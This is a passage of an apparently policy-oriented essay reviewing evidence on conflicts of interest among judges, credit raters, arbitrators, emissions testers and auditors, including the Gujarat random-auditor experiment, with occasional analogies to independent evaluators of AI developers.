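Even a clear rule can fail if nobody checks whether people follow it. Federal law forbids judges to hear a case if they or their close family own even one share in a party. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal compared court records with the financial disclosures of about 700 federal judges who held individual stocks. It found that 131 of them had broken the rule between 2010 and 2018, in 685 cases. Many of the judges said they had not known about the conflict or that their checking systems had missed it.

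The Journal also found that about two-thirds of these judges' rulings on contested motions favoured their family's financial interests. This is weak evidence of bias, because the companies were mostly large ones with good lawyers and might have won just as often before judges who owned no shares. There is stronger evidence that judges didn't comply with the recusal rule. Nearly one in five who owned shares broke it, although they only had to compare their holdings with the parties to a case, without judging motives or amounts. Congress responded in 2022 with a law that requires judges' financial disclosures to go online, where litigants can make the comparison themselves.

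No good causal study seems to have compared judges' rulings under strict and lax recusal rules. A convincing study would measure how often donors won before and after a state introduced a limit, and compare the change with trends in states that kept their old rules. Wisconsin's 2010 decision is a poor test because donor-based recusal was already rare there, and the state rewrote its campaign finance law five years later. Any such study would also be harder to interpret if a limit made donors switch from direct gifts to outside groups, because their recorded donations would then predict rulings less well even though the judges owed them just as much.

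### When nobody else can sit

If every available judge has the same conflict, the rule of necessity requires one of them to hear the case anyway. In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges sued over their own pay. Every federal judge had an interest in the result, including the Supreme Court justices who decided the case, partly in the judges' favour.

Small courts have a milder version of this problem. When a Wisconsin justice withdraws, nobody fills the seat, so the seven-member court drops to six and can split evenly. When Ziegler withdrew from the Realtors' case in 2007, her colleagues split 3–3. Another business dispute reached the court in 2009 and again in 2011, and ended 3–3 both times, with a different justice absent each time. A tie leaves the lower court's decision in place, so a withdrawal can decide who wins. The retired judges who petitioned in 2017 proposed letting appeals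 court judges fill the empty seat, which would have required amending the state constitution.

AI assessors are few and hard to replace, much like the judges on the seven-member court. METR alone has worked with five of the main developers. A rule that disqualified any evaluator with past ties to a developer, or hopes of future ones, might leave nobody who knows how to run the tests.

### Money that has not arrived yet

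The lame-duck studies suggest that judges favour donors partly because they will need money for the next campaign, but donor-based recusal rules mostly cover donations to the last one. Suppose a judge is up for re-election next year and hears a case against an insurance company that has never given her anything. She has no donation to disclose and no reason to withdraw under any of these rules. But she may well suspect that other insurers are watching and that her ruling will affect what they give.

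A donor can also benefit from cases in which it takes no part. A judge who has received $100,000 from an insurer may have to withdraw from that insurer's case. She can still hear a rival's case that raises the same legal question, and her ruling will bind the courts that hear the donor's next dispute. To prevent this, states would have to bar judges from every case that matters to an industry that funded them, which in many states would be a large part of the court's work.

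Even a perfectly enforced rule requiring recusal over donations from the parties would probably have left most of the favouritism Kang and Shepherd found in place. Their estimates concern money from business as a whole, and most of the votes they studied probably did not involve the justice's own donors.

Some of the money is also undisclosed, because Wisconsin does not require groups to report their donors if their advertisements about a candidate don't explicitly tell people how to vote. A judge may know who paid for these advertisements, but the litigants usually can't find out.

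### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

Disclosure is easier than recusal and can be used even when nobody else can do the job, but it leaves the conflicted person in place and relies on everyone else to correct for the bias. An experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, published in 2005 as *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, suggests that people are bad at this.

Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar that they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure to them. The estimators always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In some of the pairs with this conflict of interest, the experimenters told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

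Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a secret conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than estimators who knew nothing about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected a discount and because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

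Later evidence is mixed. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found similar harm in further experiments in 2011. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that people sometimes feel more pressure to follow advice after a disclosure, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when people could decide in private. But a 2013 paper by Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters is titled *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*.

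In another experiment, published in 2014, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict of interest. More of them declined when they would have to disclose it, and their advice improved. The best argument for disclosure is probably that it can work by making advisers reluctant to take the money, even if their audience is bad at correcting for bias. It should work less well where the adviser has little choice, as with an AI evaluator that depends on a developer for access.

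A safety assessment is very different from an estimate of the coins in a jar, because a professional assessor has a reputation to lose and experts may read the report closely. But like the estimators, those experts have to decide how much to discount a conclusion without knowing how much the conflict of interest has shifted it.

### The case for keeping recusal

Recusal is still worth having for the worst cases. After *Caperton*, an executive who wants to fund a judge's campaign to influence the company's appeal has to consider that the money may only get the judge disqualified from hearing it. Nobody knows how many people this has deterred. There has been no second *Caperton*, which could be because of deterrence, because such cases were already rare, or because courts are unwilling to find another.

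Recusal is also easy to carry out, at least where a substitute is available. It mainly causes some delay and takes up another judge's time. The alternatives are more expensive and hard to sustain politically. In 2009 Wisconsin passed a law giving supreme court candidates more generous public funding, but the legislature repealed it after a single supreme court election.

The last argument is about public confidence. Richard Niess, the retired judge who filed the 2026 petition in Wisconsin, said that part of the problem was a perception that "the court can be for sale". James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira tested whether recusal helps in *Campaign Support, Conflicts of Interest, and Judicial Impartiality* (2012), a survey experiment that gave Americans different versions of a story about a judge and a campaign supporter. People thought better of the court when the judge withdrew, but recusal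 restored only part of the confidence lost because of the donation. An offer of money reduced confidence by a similar amount even when the judge had turned it down.

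## Are other paid assessors lenient towards their clients?

Donors to a judge's campaign cannot hire the judge, but many other assessors work under a client-pays model, in which the firm being judged chooses and pays its assessor. Credit rating agencies and vehicle testing stations tend to favour the customers who pay them, and arbitrators tend to favour the side with more influence over who is hired. Company auditors are the strongest counterexample, because most studies find that higher fees do not make them noticeably more lenient.

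### Credit ratings

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Borrowers want high ratings because investors then accept lower interest. Rating agencies used to charge investors, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but Moody's was paid by borrowers and S&P by investors.

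*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P's switch, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the bonds should have affected Moody's ratings too, so the cause was probably a change at S&P.

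S&P raised its ratings by an average of about a fifth of a rating category. The increase lowered a borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the borrower about $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 money. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

Ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greater. That is hard to explain by the more innocent possibility that companies started giving S&P private information, much of it good news, once they were paying it. The comparison also can't show whether S&P was too harsh before 1974 or too generous afterwards.

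Defaults are a better test of accuracy. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed as a smaller agency, Fitch, took some of their business. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P considered risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe. Where it was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely, so investors could learn much less from S&P's ratings.

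Ratings also rose with Fitch's share. A 14-point increase was associated with a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−, for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time, the figure was about one in nine.

They think competition gave the agencies less reason to protect their reputations, since a good reputation is worth less when rivals will take some of the future profits. In the renewal model, this lowers *C*, the cost of being caught. They doubt that borrowers shopped around for the most lenient agency, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all American corporate bonds whether or not the borrower pays.

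Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They found no link between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for hidden differences between industries, which they argue produced the result. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after another agency, DBRS, did. The 1974 switch therefore gives stronger evidence on the effect of payment than these studies give on the effect of competition.

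An assessor's shareholders can have a similar influence to its paying clients. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5 per cent of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to companies in which these two investors held important stakes. The gap was wider where the stake was larger or the investor had held it for longer.

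Charging investors again would not necessarily make ratings neutral. Regulations often prohibit insurers and banks from holding risky bonds or make holding them expensive, so an investor who wants a high-yielding bond may also want its rating to be inflated. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields.

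### Arbitrators who need both sides' approval

Arbitrators are the closest match to a paid adjudicator for AI. When Americans open a brokerage account, they almost always have to agree to take any dispute to arbitration instead of court. FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, sends both sides a random list of possible arbitrators. Since 2007 each side has been able to strike only a limited number of names, at first four out of ten. Both sides then rank the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the case. Arbitrators earn nothing from FINRA unless the parties select them.

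Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, examined about 5,000 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. They estimated how generous each arbitrator was compared with others who heard similar cases in the same place and period. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded customers 14 percentage points less of what they had claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

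They then looked at 536 cases for which they had the full random lists. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50 per cent more likely to get the case than those who gave above-average ones. FINRA's choice of names cannot explain the difference, because the lists were random. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, the firm would strike out those who favoured customers, the customer would strike out those who favoured firms, and neither kind would have an advantage.

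Brokerage firms probably have this advantage because they go to arbitration often and keep records of arbitrators, whereas most customers go once. Customers with a specialist lawyer got arbitrators whose usual awards were about 8 points higher than those of arbitrators chosen by customers without a lawyer. The firms' advantage also shrank by more than half after 2007, when FINRA stopped letting each side strike out as many names as it liked.

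This is a selection effect, but arbitrators who want work also have a reason to become friendlier to firms, because firms are the ones who notice which arbitrators are friendly. If all arbitrators do this, comparing them will not reveal it. Egan and colleagues therefore built a model in which arbitrators weigh what they think is fair against their chance of getting another case. They estimate that customers would receive about $60,000 more on average if neither side had any say in who heard the case. They attribute about 60 per cent of that difference to firms picking friendlier arbitrators, and 40 per cent to arbitrators leaning towards firms to get picked.

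That 40 per cent corresponds to the biasing effect and lies within the range of estimates for elected judges. It is less certain than the evidence on selection, because it has to be inferred from a model. Nobody has observed what the same arbitrators would award if they didn't need to be chosen.

The model also predicts that doubling arbitrators' pay would cut the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would have more to gain from being chosen. If customers were as well informed as firms, competition for work would instead push arbitrators towards the middle. Egan and colleagues cite earlier research on disputes between unions and employers, where both sides know the arbitrators, which found that arbitrators looked much more alike. When a developer chooses an AI evaluator, no opposing party can reject the most lenient candidates.

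### The National Arbitration Forum

Companies can also choose the organisation that supplies the arbitrators. Credit card issuers often named the National Arbitration Forum in their contracts, and it became the largest American arbitrator of consumer debt disputes. Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued it in July 2009, alleging that it presented itself as independent while hiding its ties to debt collectors. According to ABA Journal's *Minn. AG Sues Credit Card Arbitration Company, Claims Hidden Industry Ties*, the suit also alleged that the Forum had encouraged card issuers to name it in their contracts.

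The alleged ties were through Accretive, a group of New York private equity funds. American Banker's *National Arbitration Forum To Cease Hearing Card Disputes* reported the state's claim that funds formed by Accretive had invested $42 million in the Forum. Accretive had also gained a majority interest in Axiant, a large debt collection agency. If this is true, the same investors stood to gain both from collecting the debts and from the body that ruled on them.

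The Forum settled less than a week after it was sued and agreed to stop handling consumer disputes, according to the Federalist Society's *National Arbitration Forum Settlement with Minnesota Attorney General* (2009). Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the Forum's rulings had been biased.

The Forum said in its defence that lenders won 93.8 per cent of debt collection cases in arbitration and more than 96 per cent in court, as quoted in American Banker's *Minnesota Files Lawsuit Against Arbitration Company*. These figures are weak evidence about whether the Forum favoured lenders. Most people whom a lender pursues for a card debt probably do owe it, and many never reply, so lenders would win nearly every case before a fair arbitrator too. Bias would show up in the few cases that borrowers seriously contested, which an overall win rate doesn't separate from the rest. Lenders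 may also have sent different kinds of cases to arbitration and to court.

The case is better evidence about the effects of disclosure. The Forum's business depended on consumers and courts accepting it as neutral, and it gave up that business within days after the state made the alleged ties public.

### Exhaust tests

Many American states leave vehicle emissions tests to private garages. The driver chooses the garage, pays for the test and wants the car to pass, while the pollution mostly harms other people.

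New York fixes the price of a vehicle test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less. Most also repair cars, and repairs and servicing can bring in more than $2,000 a year from a single customer, far more than the test fee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 New York vehicle testing stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival station within a fifth of a mile raised the chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points, from an average of 93 per cent. The increase is small, but it means about one in a hundred of the 7 per cent of cars that would otherwise fail passes instead.

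Stations with others nearby might have become more lenient for reasons other than fear of losing customers, such as learning tricks from their neighbours. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city government or a power company. These stations had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby.

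Evidence from Chile suggests that a testing company's first rival matters much more than its fifth. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studied 13 local markets where the government let in additional testing companies. It used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare results for the same car at the same station before and after a new rival arrived. The chance of passing the whole inspection, which covers emissions and safety, rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from about 90 to 95 per cent, so the failure rate roughly halved.

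The increase was largest where the existing station had been a monopoly. It began at least two quarters before the new rival opened, perhaps because stations wanted to become known for passing cars easily before drivers had a choice. Air pollution at nearby monitors rose by about 20 per cent. The rise seems large for a change in testing, but it suggests that the extra passes were not just the result of better-maintained cars.

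Barahona and colleagues think New York's figure is small because most of its garages already faced plenty of competition, so one more rival made little difference. They also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, where many stations compete, even though there were other signs of cheating there. Estimates cited by Bennett and colleagues for California, Mexico and New York suggest that testing stations pass 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should fail. Extra competition can therefore have little effect even where leniency is widespread.

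### Honest people who come to believe their client

A mechanic who passes a car that pollutes too much usually knows it should have failed. But assessors may also come to believe what suits their client. Laboratory experiments are the best way to study this because researchers can ask participants for their private opinions.

In an experiment that Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2002, volunteers read the same information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the seller's auditors and others played the buyer's. The experimenters then asked them privately what the company was really worth and offered to pay them for estimates close to those of impartial experts. The seller's auditors still gave estimates about 30 per cent higher on average than the buyer's auditors.

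The experimenters assigned the roles, so clients could not have picked auditors who already agreed with them. Lying would also have cost the volunteers money. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) similarly found that people's public statements and private judgements both moved towards the side they were working with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The researchers concluded that people believed their own biased assessments.

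Heavier penalties for concealment would probably do little to reduce this kind of bias. But the volunteers were not working as professional auditors, and they had no reputation to protect, no standards to follow and no colleague to check their work. The experiments show that sincere bias can arise very easily, but they don't show how much of it would remain in a well-run audit.

### Company auditors

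Company auditors have incentives to be lenient, because the company they audit pays them and often keeps the same firm for many years. After Enron and other accounting scandals, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argued that the American system had failed to make auditors truly independent. They used the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise auditors, who often don't realise how far this has gone.

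Researchers could test this more directly once SEC rules adopted in 2000 required American companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson reported that companies which spent relatively more on consulting from their auditor were more likely to narrowly meet analysts' profit forecasts, and made larger accounting adjustments that their business did not explain. A year later, Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew re-examined the question with different measures and found no consistent evidence that consulting fees had compromised auditors.

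Studies of more visible failures have mostly been reassuring. Mark DeFond, Kannan Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found that auditors of companies in financial trouble were no less likely to warn that the company might not survive if they earned more from consulting. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz found that companies later had to correct their accounts no more often when their auditor had sold them computer systems or internal auditing, less often when it had sold them tax advice, and more often when it had sold them other, unspecified services.

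Auditors do not seem to be more lenient with large clients either. J. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis found in 2001 that local offices of the biggest accounting firms were, if anything, stricter with clients that provided more of the office's income. A mistake with a large client does more damage to the firm's reputation, which could explain why the extra fees did not make the offices more lenient.

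Some evidence suggests that lawsuits and inspections help keep auditors honest. Marshall Geiger and Raghunandan found that after a 1995 law made it harder for American investors to sue, auditors became less likely to warn about companies that later failed. Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some from countries that did not let the US audit regulator inspect their auditors. Auditors who could be inspected gave more warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls than those who could not, a difference that did not exist before inspections began.

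Concern for its reputation does not always stop an auditor from being lenient. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, around half of it for consulting. This was well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, too little to justify risking the firm, which collapsed within a year of Enron. But Enron was far more important to the Houston office that audited it than to the firm as a whole.

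Nearly all the favourable studies compare auditors whom clients pay more with auditors whom clients pay less. If the need to please clients makes every auditor somewhat lenient, these comparisons will miss it, just as the New York study could miss leniency shared by most garages. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, changed who chose and paid the auditor, but no comparable experiment seems to exist for company accounts.

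Comparisons of fees also don't capture what companies gain by choosing a milder auditor. In 2000 Clive Lennox estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to keep or replace their auditors. This suggests that companies had some success in shopping for favourable opinions.

### What makes leniency larger or smaller

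Leniency tends to be greater when the client might take future business elsewhere. The evidence on long relationships is mixed. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had used a rating agency for longer had better ratings than similar companies but were no less likely to default. But Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) found that companies with long-serving auditors had, if anything, more reliable accounts. An auditor who stays for years learns where to look for problems, and this may outweigh the wish to keep the client.

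A client's threat to leave matters more than the length of the relationship, as New York's luxury car owners show. They were less likely than other drivers to switch garages when there were alternatives nearby, and extra competition did not make their cars more likely to pass. Letting clients choose their assessor is most dangerous when they alone make the choice and they know who is lenient. Barahona and colleagues would give each area's testing to a single company, so that drivers could not switch to a more lenient one.

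Assessors can also be more lenient when others can't check their results. New York's test was easier to manipulate for cars built before the 2001 model year, because the rules let more of the car's self-checks be incomplete. Competition raised pass rates for these cars but had almost no effect on newer ones. In an earlier study of emissions testing, *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. With corporate bonds, it may take ten or twenty years to learn whether the first rating was right, and by then the people who gave it may have left.

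Penalties need to be likely as well as severe. New York revoked the licences of 66 testing stations in 2010, fewer than 1 per cent of the state's total. In Chile, government inspectors visited stations every week without warning and could recommend ending a company's contract, but in ten years the government ended a contract only three times for issuing certificates without an inspection. Barahona and colleagues think enforcement becomes harder when rival stations cheat in similar ways, because a station that passes too many cars no longer stands out.

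## What changes when someone else chooses and pays the auditor?

The best test of the client-pays model took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists stopped about half of a large group of factories from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. The auditors at those factories became about 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the dirtiest factories then polluted less. But the reform had several parts, and Gujarat later adopted only some of them.

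### Cheap audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court order has required many of Gujarat's more polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the original system, in which each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

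An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could ban a firm that filed false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time), while plants paid about 24,000 on average. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, many auditors probably never took all the samples. The board distrusted the reports so much that it barely reviewed them.

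### The experiment

The researchers worked with the board and studied all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had three parts at first and a fourth in its second year.

- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
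- A flat fee: every auditor received 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, whatever the readings showed.
- Back-checks, in which someone else repeats part of an auditor's work: staff from engineering colleges remeasured a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- Pay for accuracy, from the second year: the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

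Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants audited under the old system, without telling the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

### Readings just below the limit

The law limited particulate matter, a mixture of fine dust and droplets, to 150 milligrams per cubic metre of air from a plant's boiler. Under the old system, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. Auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent.

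The cluster below the limit did not appear in the back-checks, so it did not come from plants controlling their pollution just enough to stay legal. The auditors also failed to identify some very clean plants. They seem to have often reported a narrow pass without measuring anything, since that would satisfy the client without looking suspiciously good.

Across eight air and water pollutants, auditors wrongly passed about 29 per cent of readings under the old system and about 5 per cent under the new one. The improvement shrank from 23 to 19 percentage points when Duflo and colleagues adjusted for differences between plants that filed audits and plants that didn't. Some auditors continued to pass readings wrongly under the new system, where 39 per cent of particulate readings fell just below the limit, against 14 per cent in the back-checks.

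Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system than under the old one. This is strong evidence that the old system biased firms' reports, because a plant's choice of a lenient firm cannot explain why that firm was stricter under the new one. The comparison is less conclusive when it uses only readings with a matching back-check (p = 0.12), since there were far fewer of them.

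### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28 per cent.

Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The average improvement also depends partly on a few extreme readings in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think these readings were genuine, because the plants had bad records and their other samples were also high.

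The dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest audit. When the board's own inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. The figure was under 10 per cent for plants that were above the limit but below one and a half times it. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even when its auditor reported truthfully.

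The new system also did nothing about plants that avoided audits altogether. In both groups, roughly 30 per cent of plants filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or thought the rules did not apply to them, but others chose to risk a penalty.

### Which part of the reform worked?

Every plant under the new system got the whole package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each part contributed. The 473 plants were too few to test the parts separately.

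Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even with a flat fee, and back-checks would have to outweigh the business an auditor could win by being known as lenient. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

Among the parts of the new system, the bonus for accuracy has the best evidence of an effect of its own. Just as the bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. But the researchers didn't give the bonus to some auditors and withhold it from others, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. Back-checks may also have improved accuracy by themselves, since at plants under the old system, audit firms that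 had recently had a reading back-checked reported more accurately.

The researchers estimated that the reform's extra cost was about $1,300 per plant and its benefit from lower pollution was about $7,300. They call these figures tentative, partly because they counted only the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution, not the cost of running it. The money for the auditors came from funds raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether plants would accept a compulsory charge.

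The blogger gulzar05 (2015) complained that the old system was too bad to be a fair comparison, and that some Indian states already used randomly assigned auditors for small building projects such as schools. The first complaint is a good reason not to expect an 80 per cent improvement elsewhere, because a company auditor with a valuable reputation has less room to improve than someone who sells a report for less than the cost of the samples. In the same post, gulzar05 accepted that the study had helped to overcome resistance to reform inside the board.

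### What Gujarat kept

In 2012 the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks, but not the accuracy bonus. It needed the court's permission and didn't put the new rules into force until January 2015. Software now matches auditors with plants, so neither plants nor board officials can choose the auditor, and plants pay a fixed price.

At the time, J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would be double-checked. Four years later this had not happened, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by 3ie, which had helped fund the experiment. Officials were reading the audit reports, but nobody returned to the plants to remeasure. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the suggestions "which were practicable". 3ie suspected that the reason was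 a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. CAG, India's national auditor, likewise describes a scheme in which the board assigns the auditors and scrutinises their reports.

Without back-checks, a flat fee can reward auditors for doing as little as possible. The fee in the experiment was about 21,000 rupees more than plants normally paid, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the results. An auditor who took the higher fee and kept inventing readings would have made more money, at least until somebody checked. Gujarat's statewide scheme removes the auditor's reason to please the plant, but not the incentive to invent readings. A lazy auditor with no client to please might still report a reading just below the limit, because it raises no questions.

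No study seems to have measured whether audits became more accurate after 2015, so the evidence for the reform still comes mainly from the two-year experiment. Duflo and colleagues warn that its results might have weakened over a longer period, for example if the people doing the back-checks had started to collude with auditors.

Other states were slow to follow Gujarat. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) published an order under which it would choose auditors at random and pay them itself. The larger plants covered would each pay the board a flat 25,000 rupees a year. 3ie found that neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also studied Gujarat's model, had changed its system by 2019. Gujarat had an advantage because the court had already created a supply of auditors there.

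India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules requiring auditors to be assigned at random. But the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company responsible for the project) among an auditor's duties, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries can hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that experts think the scheme's integrity will depend on how independent the auditors are. It also reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant. Boards this short of staff most need outside auditors, but will struggle to check the auditors' work.

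### Random auditors for Italian towns

Nobody seems to have repeated the Gujarat experiment elsewhere as a randomised trial. The closest large-scale test is an Italian reform studied in Vannutelli's *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (2022). Italian mayors used to choose the accountants who audited their towns' budgets. A 2011 law replaced the mayors' choice with a random draw, which each town adopted when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli compared towns that had already switched with towns that had not yet done so. The order in which they switched depended on old differences in the timing of auditors' terms, which mayors could not control.

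The draw broke up some close relationships between auditors and towns. Before the reform, 31 per cent of auditors lived in the town they audited and 57 per cent were reappointed for a second term. Afterwards both figures were around 1 per cent. Towns' budget surpluses rose by 8 per cent and their debt repayments by 9 per cent. Most of the extra money came from property tax, apparently because towns got better at finding people who had not been paying it.

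These results measure how towns managed their money, not whether the audits were accurate. The auditors also advised on budgets, so some of the improvement may have come from better advice. But the study separates choice from payment better than Gujarat's does, because the reform changed who chose the auditor while towns went on paying. It suggests that taking away the client's choice can help even if the client still pays.

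Vannutelli also found some evidence that hopes of reappointment made auditors more lenient. Under the old system, auditors in a second term had less hope of reappointment, and so less to gain by pleasing the mayor. The reform had a smaller effect in towns where the last auditor had been in a second term, which is consistent with those auditors having already been less lenient.

Random assignment seems to have improved audits in small Italian towns, even though it could in principle make them worse by replacing people who know the client with people who don't. The gains came mostly from towns that drew an accountant who was new to municipal auditing, although these newcomers had as much private-sector experience as the auditors who had done it before. Larger towns could draw only auditors with municipal experience, and they improved too. A later summary of the study reports that the effects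 also increased with auditors' expertise, which Vannutelli describes as a possible "bias-information trade-off". A random draw from a list of qualified people avoids much of this trade-off if the list is long enough.

Long assignments can preserve continuity. Italian auditors serve three-year terms, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An AI auditor would probably need a long assignment too, because understanding a developer's training and monitoring takes far longer than a day. The shortage of qualified AI assessors is a bigger difficulty than continuity, since a random draw needs several candidates without conflicts of interest.

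Italy partly reversed its reform in December 2019 when, during negotiations with the national government, large municipalities regained the power to choose the head of their audit committee.

### When the regulator orders the review

In Britain, if the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is worried about a bank, insurer or other firm, it can order a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The FCA sets the questions and the firm pays. Either may appoint the reviewer, but the FCA must approve the firm's choice.

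When the FCA orders a review of a firm, the firm itself usually appoints the reviewer. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, the regulator ordered 31 reviews that year and appointed the reviewer in only five. Eleven reviewing firms carried out all 31 reviews.

The FCA has recently used this power less. *Use the (en)force(ment)* (Allinson, 2024) reported a sharp rise in reviews in 2023/24, but *FCA publishes skilled persons data for Q2 2025* (Wiles, 2025) reported six between July and September 2025, down from 14 in the same months of 2024.

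The 19 reviews completed in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each, but many reviews cost much less. Three of the 19 concerned insurance and cost about £625,000 altogether, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). The FCA's *Information on the number of reports on authorised firms by skilled persons* (2025) shows that 20 reviews of pension and investment firms ordered in 2023/24 had cost £6.4 million by the end of March 2025, with some still unfinished.

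Cost is one of the main complaints. Allinson, a lawyer, writes that firms are particularly keen to avoid these reviews because they have to pay for them. Insurance Times quotes another complaint, that the broader reviews need a lot of preparation and "can feel like a fishing expedition". The FCA has little financial reason to keep a review narrow, since the firm pays, and a reviewer who finds more to investigate may earn more.

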